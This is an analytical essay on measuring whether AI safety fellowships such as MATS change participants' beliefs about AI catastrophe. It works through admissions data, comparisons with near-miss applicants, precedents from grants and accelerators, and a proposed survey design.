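Student groups in effective altruism have compared scores with outcomes more systematically. Yale's group scored each applicant it interviewed for its introductory fellowship from 1 to 5 on six qualities. It later ranked the fellows by how involved they became, from dropping out of the fellowship to becoming the group's president, and calculated the rank correlation with their interview scores.

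| Round | Interviewed | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

Yale, one of the few groups that had recommended selective fellowships, withdrew that advice. Its organisers reasoned that if scores could not distinguish among the people they had admitted, there was no evidence that the last person admitted was better than the first person rejected.

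Several readers objected that Yale had looked only at people it admitted. One compared this to finding that height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players and concluding that teams should stop choosing tall ones. The players are all tall, so the remaining differences in height matter little next to everything else. Statisticians call this range restriction. If ρ is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is

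$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 u^2}}$$

for a straight-line relationship with even scatter. With normally distributed scores, admitting the top half reduces the spread to about 0.6 of its original size, so a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants shrinks to 0.33 among those admitted. If the programme admits only the top tenth, it shrinks to 0.23.

Yale's organisers replied that range restriction could not explain everything, because in some rounds they had turned away few of the people they interviewed. This was true of the spring rounds. Combining the four intervals gives a correlation near zero, with a range of roughly −0.35 to 0.3. A strong correlation among all interviewees is therefore unlikely, but one of 0.4 would still fit, because it would appear as about 0.25 among the admitted half. The organisers did not follow up the rejected applicants. Only about three of them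 ever became involved, all by reapplying and completing the fellowship.

At the London School of Economics group, which rejected about 60% of its applicants, total application scores explained about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance, which combined their involvement with the quality of their contributions to discussions. The interview accounted for nearly all of the scores' ability to predict the quality of those contributions. But the interview was also a group discussion, and facilitators judged people in both settings, so some of the agreement may reflect facilitators liking the same people both times. Scores for altruism, open-mindedness and commitment, taken from the written application, did not predict overall performance.

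The London group also compared admitted with rejected applicants, a comparison that none of the 17 audited programmes had published. Admitted applicants were 35% more likely to take part in the group's other activities. Once the organisers controlled for application scores, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.76). The sample was small and they counted only activities during one term, but the result suggests that much of the raw difference was due to selection.

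This evidence supports a modest version of Thomas-Walters's premise. Scores carry some information, though not enough to confidently separate applicants ranked close together. But all three studies tested how well scores predict performance or involvement. A score that doesn't predict who will become a good researcher can still favour worried applicants, as BlueDot's criteria probably do.

### The two precedents

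Thomas-Walters cited two studies of competitive programmes outside AI safety. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. Each committee ranked its applicants and funded everyone above a strict cutoff, so they compared applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above it |
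|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won received about €180,000 more in later funding than those who narrowly lost, not counting the original grant. Publications and citations did not jump at the funding cutoff, so better research does not seem to explain the gap.

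The losers applied less often than the winners, but not because they had left academia or the country. Among those who did apply, about 25% of losers and 44% of winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and the extra applicants had succeeded at a rate between those two, the 16-point gap in winning would have been 5 to 8 points smaller. Bol and colleagues suggested telling narrow losers how close they had come, so that they would not think it hopeless to try again.

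This matters for any study that uses near-miss applicants, because it suggests that being rejected changes what people do. Chan had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar programme turned them down. If rejection also lowers such people's catastrophe estimates, it would account for part of the gap in beliefs at the cutoff. A funder who used that gap to estimate what would happen without the fellowship would then overestimate the fellowship's effect on beliefs, because nobody would be rejected from a fellowship that did not exist. Rejection might also have the opposite effect on some people. *Early-career setback and future career impact* lists reasons why failure can help a career, including that it teaches lessons and makes people try harder.

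The second precedent is closer to a fellowship. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, brings young companies to Santiago for six months and gives them about $40,000 and office space. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) used data on 3,258 applicants in seven cohorts. Three to five randomly assigned judges scored each application, and the programme usually took about the top 100. Some winners declined and officials made exceptions, so ranking above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that the money and office space alone helped companies grow or survive.

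About 15 companies per cohort also won places in a school with monthly progress meetings, mentors and introductions. Companies competed for these places by pitching to judges, and staff generally turned down those that scored below 3.6. Companies just above that mark were about 50 percentage points more likely to get in than those just below it. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimated that the school made companies 21% more likely to raise money and roughly doubled their number of employees. But companies just above the mark were also more likely to have raised money before they joined, mostly from family and friends. A baseline survey of beliefs would be used to look for this kind of early difference.

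To measure success, they searched LinkedIn, Facebook and a business database for all the applicants. They also sent applicants a survey, and 9% replied. A later survey that the programme sent only to its participants had a response rate of 72.4%. The two rates are not directly comparable because the surveys took place more than a year apart, but they suggest that rejected applicants may be much less likely than participants to answer a request from the same programme. A study of companies can use public data when few applicants reply, but a study of catastrophe estimates with a 9% response rate would have very little to analyse.

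### Objections and replies

Kidd's objections were mostly about MATS. He said MATS cannot make mentors accept other applicants, because mentors choose the fellows, volunteer their time and want only the best candidates. Thomas-Walters replied that her design would not require this, since it only looks back at decisions mentors have already made. The mentors' role complicates the analysis, because each may have had a separate ranking and cutoff. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, MATS moved to central review of applications in summer 2026, which may make later rounds easier to study.

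He also argued that the results would come too late. MATS's most important achievements, such as new research organisations, tend to appear 6 to 18 months after the programme ends, and he expected artificial general intelligence within a few years. A retrospective study of careers avoids most of this delay, because 18 months have already passed for many earlier cohorts, but a study that compares beliefs with a baseline has to wait. Still, a result in 2028 could inform programmes running then, and collecting the baseline answers takes few resources.

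Kidd added that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, rather than to find people who would otherwise never have entered. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% of respondents thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Thomas-Walters welcomed the point because researchers can compare how long people above and below the cutoff took to find a first role.

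Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, thought the design would miss the participants who matter most. They said the top three people in a typical group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the organisers run the bootcamp mostly for those three. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would reveal nothing about them. Someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism raised a similar worry, and Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to marginal ones. None of them offered data on how much the strongest applicants gain. The objection is weaker for catastrophe estimates, which range only from 0 to 100%, so one fellow's change of mind cannot dominate a cohort's average the way one fellow's research can dominate its useful output.

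The same person doubted that cutoffs are arbitrary. ML4Good may admit only the 15 applicants who meet its standard even when it has room for 25. An absolute bar does not rule out the method. Start-Up Chile used one, a mark of 3.6, and the ML4Good contributor expected the 15th and 16th applicants to be much alike. But if organisers look at the scores first and then draw the line where quality falls off sharply, the people on either side will differ because of how the line was chosen. Fixing the bar before scoring begins, or setting it by the number of beds, would avoid this.

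A hiring manager from industry pointed out that panels can score inconsistently. After one failed hiring round, he found that panellists had used the same labels to mean different things, and this wasn't visible in the final scores. He suggested checking how far apart the marks are when several people score the same application, and asking panellists to write down separately what they were looking for. Within one round, this inconsistency does little harm because it just adds luck to the ranking. It matters more when researchers pool programmes, because a 7 from one panel may correspond to a 5 from another. Measuring distance from each cutoff in ranks rather than marks would solve part of the problem.

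### Drawing lots

One participant with experience of global health research wanted stronger evidence than any comparison of existing applicants could give. He proposed that MATS randomise admission among its best applicants for one round and follow both groups, for three to five years if necessary. Kidd at first thought this was meant to test how well MATS selects people, and considered the gain too small to justify giving top mentors weaker fellows. The participant explained that he wanted to measure the programme's effect on its fellows.

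He felt that a lottery would be harsh on a top applicant who lost the draw. Another participant replied that the order among the best applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery with rules announced in advance could be fairer than a falsely precise ranking. Programmes could give those who lost the draw a certificate stating that they had qualified.

A lottery among borderline applicants, like the one Fodor and Tidmarsh had recommended for conferences, would address much of Kidd's concern. Suppose a fellowship with 60 places admits its top 40 applicants outright and draws the other 20 from those ranked 41 to 80. On average, 10 of the 60 fellows would come from outside the top 60, and mentors would keep all their favourites. Applicants who lost a draw would also have less reason to be discouraged than those rejected on merit, so their later beliefs would be a better guide to what would have happened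 without the fellowship. But the comparison would have only 20 applicants in each group, and it would not show how the fellowship affected the top 40.

### ML4Good's response

The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good offers free eight-day residential courses, with technical and governance tracks, to people who want to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to *ML4Good summer 2026 bootcamps applications open* (2026). It reported that the assessment included the survey's response rate, an estimate covering non-respondents, the full cost per outcome and the main caveats. ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the courses ran. It had no comparison group but said it would aim to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

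ML4Good is well placed to follow rejected applicants. Each bootcamp has typically drawn 130 to 150 applications, from which staff interview about 40 people and admit about 20. With around 12 bootcamps a year, about 240 people are rejected after an interview, although some may have applied more than once. ML4Good already makes participants commit to answering surveys after the course. To avoid a large difference in response rates between admitted and rejected applicants, it would need a similar commitment from everyone who applies, before they hear the decision.

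Other organisations have taken smaller steps. Kidd said MATS was working on a new impact analysis, and Coefficient Giving has considered a project to set common standards for how programmes track their results. Kairos, which runs several AI safety programmes, is building a database of participants and job applicants who agree to share their information, and Thomas-Walters thought it could supply most of what a pooled study needs. None of these organisations appears to have published a follow-up of rejected applicants since the audit.

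## How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

A study of near-miss applicants needs an admission score and a cutoff, and *MATS fellow selection* (2026) helps to show whether MATS has them. It is an unsigned set of 31 short analyses of MATS's application data, dated 10 May 2026, covering how the fellowship picked its summer 2026 cohort and four earlier ones. It is not on MATS's own website. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows, 100 mentors and a multi-stage admissions process, but does not give the number of applicants at each stage.

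The analysis is probably genuine. The analyst had data that only MATS should hold, such as mentors' rankings of applicants. The analysis counts 126 offers among 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%, which fits the selection rate of about 4–7% that MATS gives prospective applicants. The details are less reliable. The technical notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, which people use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did much of the work. Several of the written conclusions contradict the analysis's own tables, which are safer to rely on.

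### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

In the 2025 round, each MATS mentor reviewed applications independently. For summer 2026, MATS used a central review. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. An AI system screened out those who clearly fell short, and AI systems then scored the rest against written criteria. Applicants who passed could apply to particular research streams, whose mentors ranked the people they wanted. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the totals.

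| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview, a work test or a ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |
| Waitlisted | 63 | 2.9% |

All 189 people whom a stream ranked received an offer or a place on the waitlist. Most of the others dropped out either between the first screen and mentor review (1,187) or when mentors reviewed but did not rank them (615).

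The figure of 804 is uncertain. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 1,059 people reached mentor review, apparently because it counts everyone who listed streams to apply to. Anyone using this stage in a study would first have to find out whether mentors read the other 255 applications.

### The composite score

In the empirical track, the largest with 1,683 applicants, the AI grades were combined into a composite score between 0 and 4. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula:

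$$C = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S, \qquad T = 0.50\,E + 0.30\,W + 0.20\,M$$

R stands for research skills, S for soft skills and T for technical execution, which combines machine learning engineering (E), software engineering (W) and mathematics (M). The multiplier m is 1 if an applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they chose, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Someone with R = 3, T = 2.7 and S = 2 would score 2.75 with directly relevant experience and 2.15 with distant experience.

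The formula does not measure beliefs about risk. The multiplier could still favour worried applicants, because people who have done research close to an AI safety stream's topic are more likely to care about AI safety.

The analyst calls the composite the number that decided who reached the mentors. If so, it would be an admission score with a cutoff, and the share of applicants getting through should rise sharply at some point. It rises gradually instead:

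| Empirical applicants by composite score | Reached mentor review | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, as a share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16.4% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 29.7% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Third fifth | 31.2% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 57.9% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

Between a sixth and a third of the people in the lowest three fifths reached the mentors, although the analyst concluded that they "essentially never" did. A strict cutoff that let the same number through would have passed everyone in the top two fifths, about a third of the middle fifth and nobody below that.

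### Ways around the gate

Some applicants reached mentor review by other routes. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that MATS advanced 14 people because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and 133 because an AI system had recommended them to particular streams. These two routes account for at most 147 of the roughly 260 people from the lowest three fifths who reached the mentors. Applicants could choose several tracks, so many of the rest may have advanced because of a theory or policy application, where their low composite score didn't affect the decision.

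That would also explain a result that a strict gate could not produce. The 14 people with high coding scores had failed to clear the gate, yet their composite scores averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for all empirical applicants at mentor review.

The analysis gives the gate's threshold as 0.00, which can't be right. Scores start at 0, so that threshold would stop nobody, yet the gate stopped applicants who averaged 1.78. The analyst may have taken the lowest score among people who reached the mentors, including those who came in through other tracks. Without the true threshold, nobody outside MATS can measure a jump there. MATS has the individual scores and could search for the threshold, as Dobbie and Fryer did for Teach For America, preferably among applicants who chose only the empirical track.

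The analyst also found that no stream had ranked any of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced by the normal route. Those 14 cannot have been the people who only just cleared the gate, because they averaged 0.06, far below the rejected applicants' 1.78. The finding therefore doesn't show that barely clearing the gate gave applicants no benefit.

The fourth quintile is a better guide, since a little over half of that group passed the gate. Streams ranked 14% of the applicants they reviewed, and about three quarters of ranked empirical applicants received offers. Passing the gate therefore gave people in this group roughly a 10% chance of an offer, while almost nobody who failed it had any chance. The jumps at Teach For America's cutoff were three to four times as large. With a jump of only 10 percentage points, a fellowship that raised its members' catastrophe estimates by 4 points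 would produce a gap of 0.4 points at the gate, too small for a survey to detect.

The analyst recommended that in future MATS reject everyone below about the 30th to 40th percentile of those at mentor review, saying that streams almost never ranked them. The figures in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* do not support this reasoning. Streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2% and 28% of applicants in the five lowest tenths, starting from the bottom. Rejecting the lowest three tenths would have removed about 32 of the 130 ranked people in that sample. The percentiles may also contain an error, because the drop from 17 out of 56 in one tenth to 1 out of 62 in the next is too big to be chance.

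### Where admission was decided

Mentors decided who got in by ranking applicants. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 46 streams, whose mentors considered 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream and ranked 257, or about 3%. Five streams ranked nobody, one ranked 25 people, and most lists had fewer than ten names. Mentors could see an AI system's recommendation for each pairing, but it favoured the applicant 91% of the time, so mentors still had to do nearly all the choosing.

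Each list has its own cutoff between the last person to get an offer and the first who did not. The 63 waitlisted applicants are the natural comparison group for the 126 with offers. Streams had ranked all 189, so mentors had looked closely at them and wanted to work with them. The other rejected applicants include people whom the AI system screened out and people whom no mentor wanted, and they probably differ from the fellows in many more ways.

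Some applicants may also have been waitlisted partly because there were few places. Among applicants ranked by a stream, 80% of those who chose the technical governance track received offers, compared with 48% of those who chose theory. Some applicants chose both, and the offer may have come from a third track, but the difference suggests that a theorist could miss out for lack of places. A researcher would still have to compare people within the same stream. Theorists may well hold different catastrophe estimates from people who run experiments, and comparing everyone who received an offer with everyone on the waitlist would mix that difference with the effect of the fellowship.

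Comparing applicants within streams leaves small groups. The 63 waitlisted people were spread across about 40 lists, which is one or two per list on average, although some people appear on several. A researcher would have to pool the lists, as Thomas-Walters proposed doing with whole programmes.

For its winter 2027 round, MATS describes a match that uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings. If the summer 2026 round worked similarly, an applicant's chance depended partly on where higher-ranked applicants preferred to go, which is close to luck from the applicant's point of view, and partly on which streams the applicant had applied to, which is not luck. Of the 108 people who had accepted by the time of the analysis, 40 (37%) went to their first-choice stream and 66 (61%) to one of their top three.

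Applicants had accepted 108 offers and had declined or not yet accepted the other 18, so MATS may have later admitted some people from the waitlist. A follow-up survey would need to record who eventually took part.

### How much luck is in a list

Comparing people within a list works better if the order is noisy. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* gives the correlation between the composite score and the mentors' order for 25 streams that ranked at least five people. It ranges from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20. The analyst took this as a sign that mentors in different streams look for different things. They probably do, but the lists are too short to show it. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five people has a standard deviation of 0.5, so values of −0.6 and +0.7 would be unremarkable even if mentors in every stream gave the composite the same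 weight.

The low median suggests that people near the top and bottom of a list have similar composite scores. They could still differ in other ways, because a mentor who ignores the composite may be ranking people by something else, such as how seriously they take the risks.

Data from earlier cohorts also suggest that applications are a rough guide to performance. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, in three cohorts of between 55 and 67 people. Scores on the coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Range restriction probably lowers these figures, as it did for Yale's interview scores, but waitlisted and narrowly admitted applicants all come from the strong end of the pool, where applications predict performance least well.

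*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by someone who applied to nine streams for the autumn 2026 cohort. Eight rejected them and the ninth offered them a place. They had scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, which they thought was near the bottom of the range, and had no AI safety experience on their CV.

### Ranking AI risks in the expected order

The composite score leaves out beliefs, but the application form did not. It asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 according to how closely it matched a reference order. MATS calls this the theory-of-change score, after the term for a person's account of how their work would lead to the result they want. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows how it relates to mentors' choices:

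| Applicants by theory-of-change score | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth of scores were four times as likely to appear on a mentor's ranked list as those in the lowest fifth. They made up about a fifth of all applicants and about a third of those ranked. Based on the table, the average score was roughly 69 among all applicants and 77 among those ranked.

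This is the clearest evidence that an AI safety fellowship's admissions favour people with particular views about AI risk, but it doesn't show that anyone used the score to make a decision. The score is not part of the composite, and applicants who know the field well enough to give the expected order may simply have stronger research records. The analyst thought that most of the link between the score and being ranked arose before mentor review, because the score predicted less well among the empirical applicants who had reached the mentors. But the drop was small: a randomly chosen ranked person had a 64.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unranked one among all applicants, and a 61.2% chance among those at mentor review. A figure of 50% would mean that the score had no predictive value. Either mentors also preferred people who gave the expected order, or they preferred something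 correlated with it. According to *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the score to the composite improved predictions of who would be ranked by about 3 points on the same scale, a gain that could be due to chance.

The analysis does not include the reference order, so it is unclear which risks MATS thinks should come first. MATS describes its only goal as reducing catastrophic AI risks, so these probably rank high. But like the 2022 summer fellows' rankings of existential risks, the score does not show how likely applicants think a catastrophe is. An applicant who thinks a catastrophe is very likely but expects it to come from an unusual source could receive a low score.

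As an invented example of how much this pattern could select for belief, suppose that the average catastrophe estimate rises steadily with the score, from 10% in the lowest fifth of applicants to 30% in the highest. The average would be about 20% among all applicants and about 23% among those ranked, so preferring high scorers would raise the cohort's average by only about 3 points. Essays, references and mentors' interviews could raise it further. The analyst found that, among types of reference, those from AI safety organisations best predicted selection, and people with such references have usually spent time among others who worry about AI.

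Applicants may also score highly because they know which views MATS holds, not because they share them. MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment" and that they should already be familiar with AI risk models. Anyone who has read this advice and a few introductory articles can guess roughly which order MATS has in mind.

A catastrophe estimate on the same form would have the same problem, and applicants would probably not all exaggerate equally. Those who know the field best would know which answers sound right, and they are also more likely to get in. If admitted applicants overstated their worry by 8 points and rejected applicants by 2, the survey would overstate the difference between the groups at admission by 6 points. If both groups later answered honestly, a programme that had raised fellows' estimates by 6 points relative to the rejected applicants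 would seem to have had no effect.

### Applicants who had applied before

About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants (569 people) said they had applied to MATS before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked people whose history is known, or nearly half.

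The analyst attributed most of the gap to the earlier stages. But among empirical applicants who reached mentor review, streams still ranked 25.9% of those who had applied before and 14.6% of first-time applicants, although the two groups had almost the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44). Returning applicants may have learned to write better applications or made contacts in the field. Or perhaps only the more determined and promising people apply again.

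MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. Crossover could therefore be common among near-miss applicants. The form asked whether someone had applied before, but not when or how far they got, so the analysis cannot show how many returning applicants had narrowly missed a place.

Repeat applications could also show how much the views of people interested in the field change without the fellowship. If the form had asked for a catastrophe estimate each time, MATS would have two answers from each returning applicant, given months or years apart, without needing a follow-up survey. The answers would leave out people who had lost interest and not reapplied, however, including those who had stopped worrying about AI.

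Anything returning applicants had read about AI risk to improve their chances would also affect their baseline answers. The applicant pool changes between rounds too, so a measurement of selection from one year may not apply to the next. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications for one earlier cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026, before the analyst removed duplicates.

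### What MATS asks its alumni

MATS has far more information about the people it admits than about those it rejects. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two replied, or 46%. Of these, 49% worked or interned on AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Since starting the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong. Asked about the programme's effect, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without it.

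Non-response is not the main weakness of these career figures. About 157 alumni were surveyed and 72 replied, so if none of the others worked in the field, the share would fall from 78% to about 36%. But MATS said it was separately looking up where each of its alumni worked, and its current figure for everyone who took part before 2026 is 75%. The two figures cover different cohorts, but alumni who replied to the survey do not seem to have been much more likely to work in AI safety than those who did not.

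The lack of a matching figure for similar people who did not get in is a harder problem, and BlueDot's count of its 2022 students has the same problem. The words "possibly" and "probably" in the publication question are also vague. Someone who thinks their paper had a 70% chance of appearing anyway could honestly choose "possibly".

Thomas-Walters was struck that 30% of the alumni in this survey, about 22 people, said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS had paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023 and wanted to know whether alumni would have accepted less. They answered after the programme, when they knew what they had gained from it, so the figure may overstate how many would have come without a stipend when they applied. It also leaves out anyone who could not have afforded to apply. If MATS asked all applicants the same question before announcing its decisions, the answers could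 measure commitment at baseline, though applicants might worry about losing the stipend.

Neither this survey nor a later one appears to have asked about the likelihood of catastrophe. Some alumni described changes in how they thought. One wrote that the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Those world-models could include views on how dangerous AI is, but the example this person gave was their understanding of how transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, work. 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. Mentors and fellows could both plausibly influence catastrophe estimates, and both groups are selected before they reach MATS.

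The second survey went out in the third quarter of 2025 and drew 123 replies. The analyst used 106 of them in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which doesn't give the number of people invited. Almost a third of the 106 belonged to the summer 2025 cohort, which had just finished or was still under way, so their answers are weak evidence of lasting effects. In most cohorts, at least 90% of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation. The analyst warned that engaged and successful people were more likely to reply, and that alumni's opinions about what MATS did for them can't replace a controlled estimate.

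When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analyst concluded that alumni credited skills less often than connections and credentials, although skills were the most common answer. A better CV or a reference could raise someone's chance of getting a job without changing what they believe, so a comparison with waitlisted applicants could show a large effect on careers and none on catastrophe estimates.

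Mentors have also rated fellows on their AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, which is the closest MATS comes to measuring views after admission. These ratings are a poor substitute for asking fellows their views, because a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four qualities that mentors assess. A fellow who does excellent research will therefore tend to get a high mark for mission alignment as well. The ratings cover only fellows, and the alumni surveys also leave out waitlisted applicants, although MATS already has their names, applications and places on the mentors' lists.

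## A worked study design for measuring belief change

MATS has ranked lists of applicants and records of who received offers, but it does not appear to have asked everyone on those lists to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A study of a cohort the size of summer 2026, which had 126 offers and a waitlist of 63, would need a baseline survey and three follow-ups. It would be hard to get honest answers and a high enough response rate.

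### The baseline survey

Applicants should receive the survey after they submit their application, so that they don't treat it as part of the application, and before they hear any decision, since the news could affect their answers. MATS only identifies its near-miss applicants at the end of its selection process, so the survey has to go to all of its roughly 2,200 applicants. It should reach them within days of the deadline, because an interview with a mentor could also change their views. The follow-ups can concentrate on the 189 people whom mentors ranked, plus a random sample of the rest to show how applicants' views drift in general.

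An outside group, such as a university survey team, should run the study. MATS would send the group each applicant's email address with a code number, and later each person's places on the mentors' lists and the final decision. The group would keep the individual answers and give MATS only pooled results. The first page of the survey would tell applicants that reviewers cannot see their answers.

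Some applicants would probably exaggerate anyway, as job applicants do. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies that compared applicants' personality scores with non-applicants'. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern changed for jobs such as sales, which suggests that people exaggerate the traits they think the employer wants.

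People who apply for a job may really be more conscientious than people who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of faking. Hu and Connelly's *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (2021) instead combined 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once when little depended on it. People scored moderately higher as applicants, by about 0.59 standard deviations on conscientiousness and 0.44 on extraversion, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). The difference was larger in studies where the high-stakes test came first, which is the order a fellowship survey would follow.

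If catastrophe estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and fellowship applicants exaggerate them as much as job applicants exaggerate their conscientiousness, the average baseline answer would be about 15 points too high. The comparison is loose because every employer wants conscientious staff, whereas a fellowship applicant may worry that 95% looks unhinged and 2% looks uncommitted. Such applicants would shift their answers towards the middle, and the average might hardly change.

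MATS could measure the exaggeration by putting the catastrophe question on the application form itself for a random 200 applicants, who would assume that reviewers might read the answer. If nearly all of these 200 and the other 2,000 answered, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an average exaggeration of 5 points. Researchers would leave the 200 out of the main study, which would remove about 17 of the 189 ranked people.

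### Wording the question

The survey should ask for the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future, before 1 January 2100. It should specify whether misuse counts, because otherwise someone who fears AI-designed pandemics and someone who fears AI systems taking over may answer different questions. It should also ask people to account for what governments and companies are likely to do, since the Harvard poll told respondents to assume that companies would be unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. The wording must stay the same for years.

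Respondents should type a number, with decimals allowed. With the Harvard poll's 20-point ranges, someone who moved from 45% to 55% would have ticked the same box both times.

A fixed end date is better than a phrase such as "in the next 50 years", which would refer to a different period at each survey. A distant date is also better than a near one. Suppose someone surveyed at the end of 2026 puts the chance of a catastrophe before the end of 2035 at 20%, spread evenly over the nine years. Two years later, with no catastrophe, the same view of the yearly risk implies about 16%. Estimates in both groups would fall in the same way, so the comparison between them would still be valid, but the change within each group would look like growing optimism. With an end date of 2100, the two years would make little difference.

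A few related forecasts would help to interpret any change:

- the probability that AI systems can do nearly all human intellectual work by 2035, and the probability of catastrophe if they can
- the probability of a disaster unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war, before 2100
- two or three predictions about AI that will come true or fail before the last follow-up

The first pair separates a change in how soon people expect powerful AI from a change in how dangerous they think it is. Suppose a fellow believes that only powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and for simplicity that both parts of the question ask about the same date. At first they give a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives by then and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does, so their overall chance of catastrophe is 30%. A year later they give 90% and 40%, so it is 36%. Their overall estimate has risen by 6 points even though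 they now think the technology is less dangerous.

Researchers should also decide in advance how to measure change. Moving from 1% to 5% and from 40% to 44% are both rises of 4 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by about 1.2. Percentage points are easier to explain and suit a comparison of group averages. Analysing changes in odds would give more weight to sceptics who begin to take the risk seriously.

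The baseline should record which courses and fellowships applicants have already taken. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows that the summer 2026 form already included questions about this and about how long each person had been involved with AI safety. Researchers could use the answers to compare newcomers with people whose views an earlier programme may have shaped.

### Three follow-ups

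The outside group would send the same questions at the end of the programme, and again 12 and 24 months later. The end-of-programme survey could overstate any lasting effect, because fellows would still be surrounded by colleagues and arguments. Since some fellows stay on for up to a year, only the 24-month survey would reach everyone well after they had left.

Fellows and waitlisted applicants must receive each survey on the same day and the same payment for replying. Paying all 189 people $50 per reply for three follow-ups would cost at most $28,350, about as much as three months of stipends for two fellows at MATS's 2023 rate.

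### Pooling the mentors' lists

About 40 MATS streams ranked applicants, and most of their lists are too short to study alone. French university admissions have a similar structure on a much larger scale. Until 2017, each degree programme ranked its applicants by undisclosed criteria, and a central system made offers down each list until the places were full. In *Older Schoolmate Spillovers on Higher Education Choices*, Bechichi and Kenedi (2024) used these lists to study whether pupils follow older schoolmates to the same degree. They pooled thousands of lists by setting the rank of the last person admitted to zero on each one. They compared schools whose best-placed applicant was up to 20 places above that rank with schools whose best-placed applicant was up to 20 places below it.

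The cutoffs were close to random for the schools, because they depended on all the other applicants' preferences and nobody could predict them. Schools just above the cutoff were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have someone apply to the same degree the next year. Bechichi and Kenedi could detect such a small effect because they had 375,566 observations, whereas a MATS cohort has 189 ranked people.

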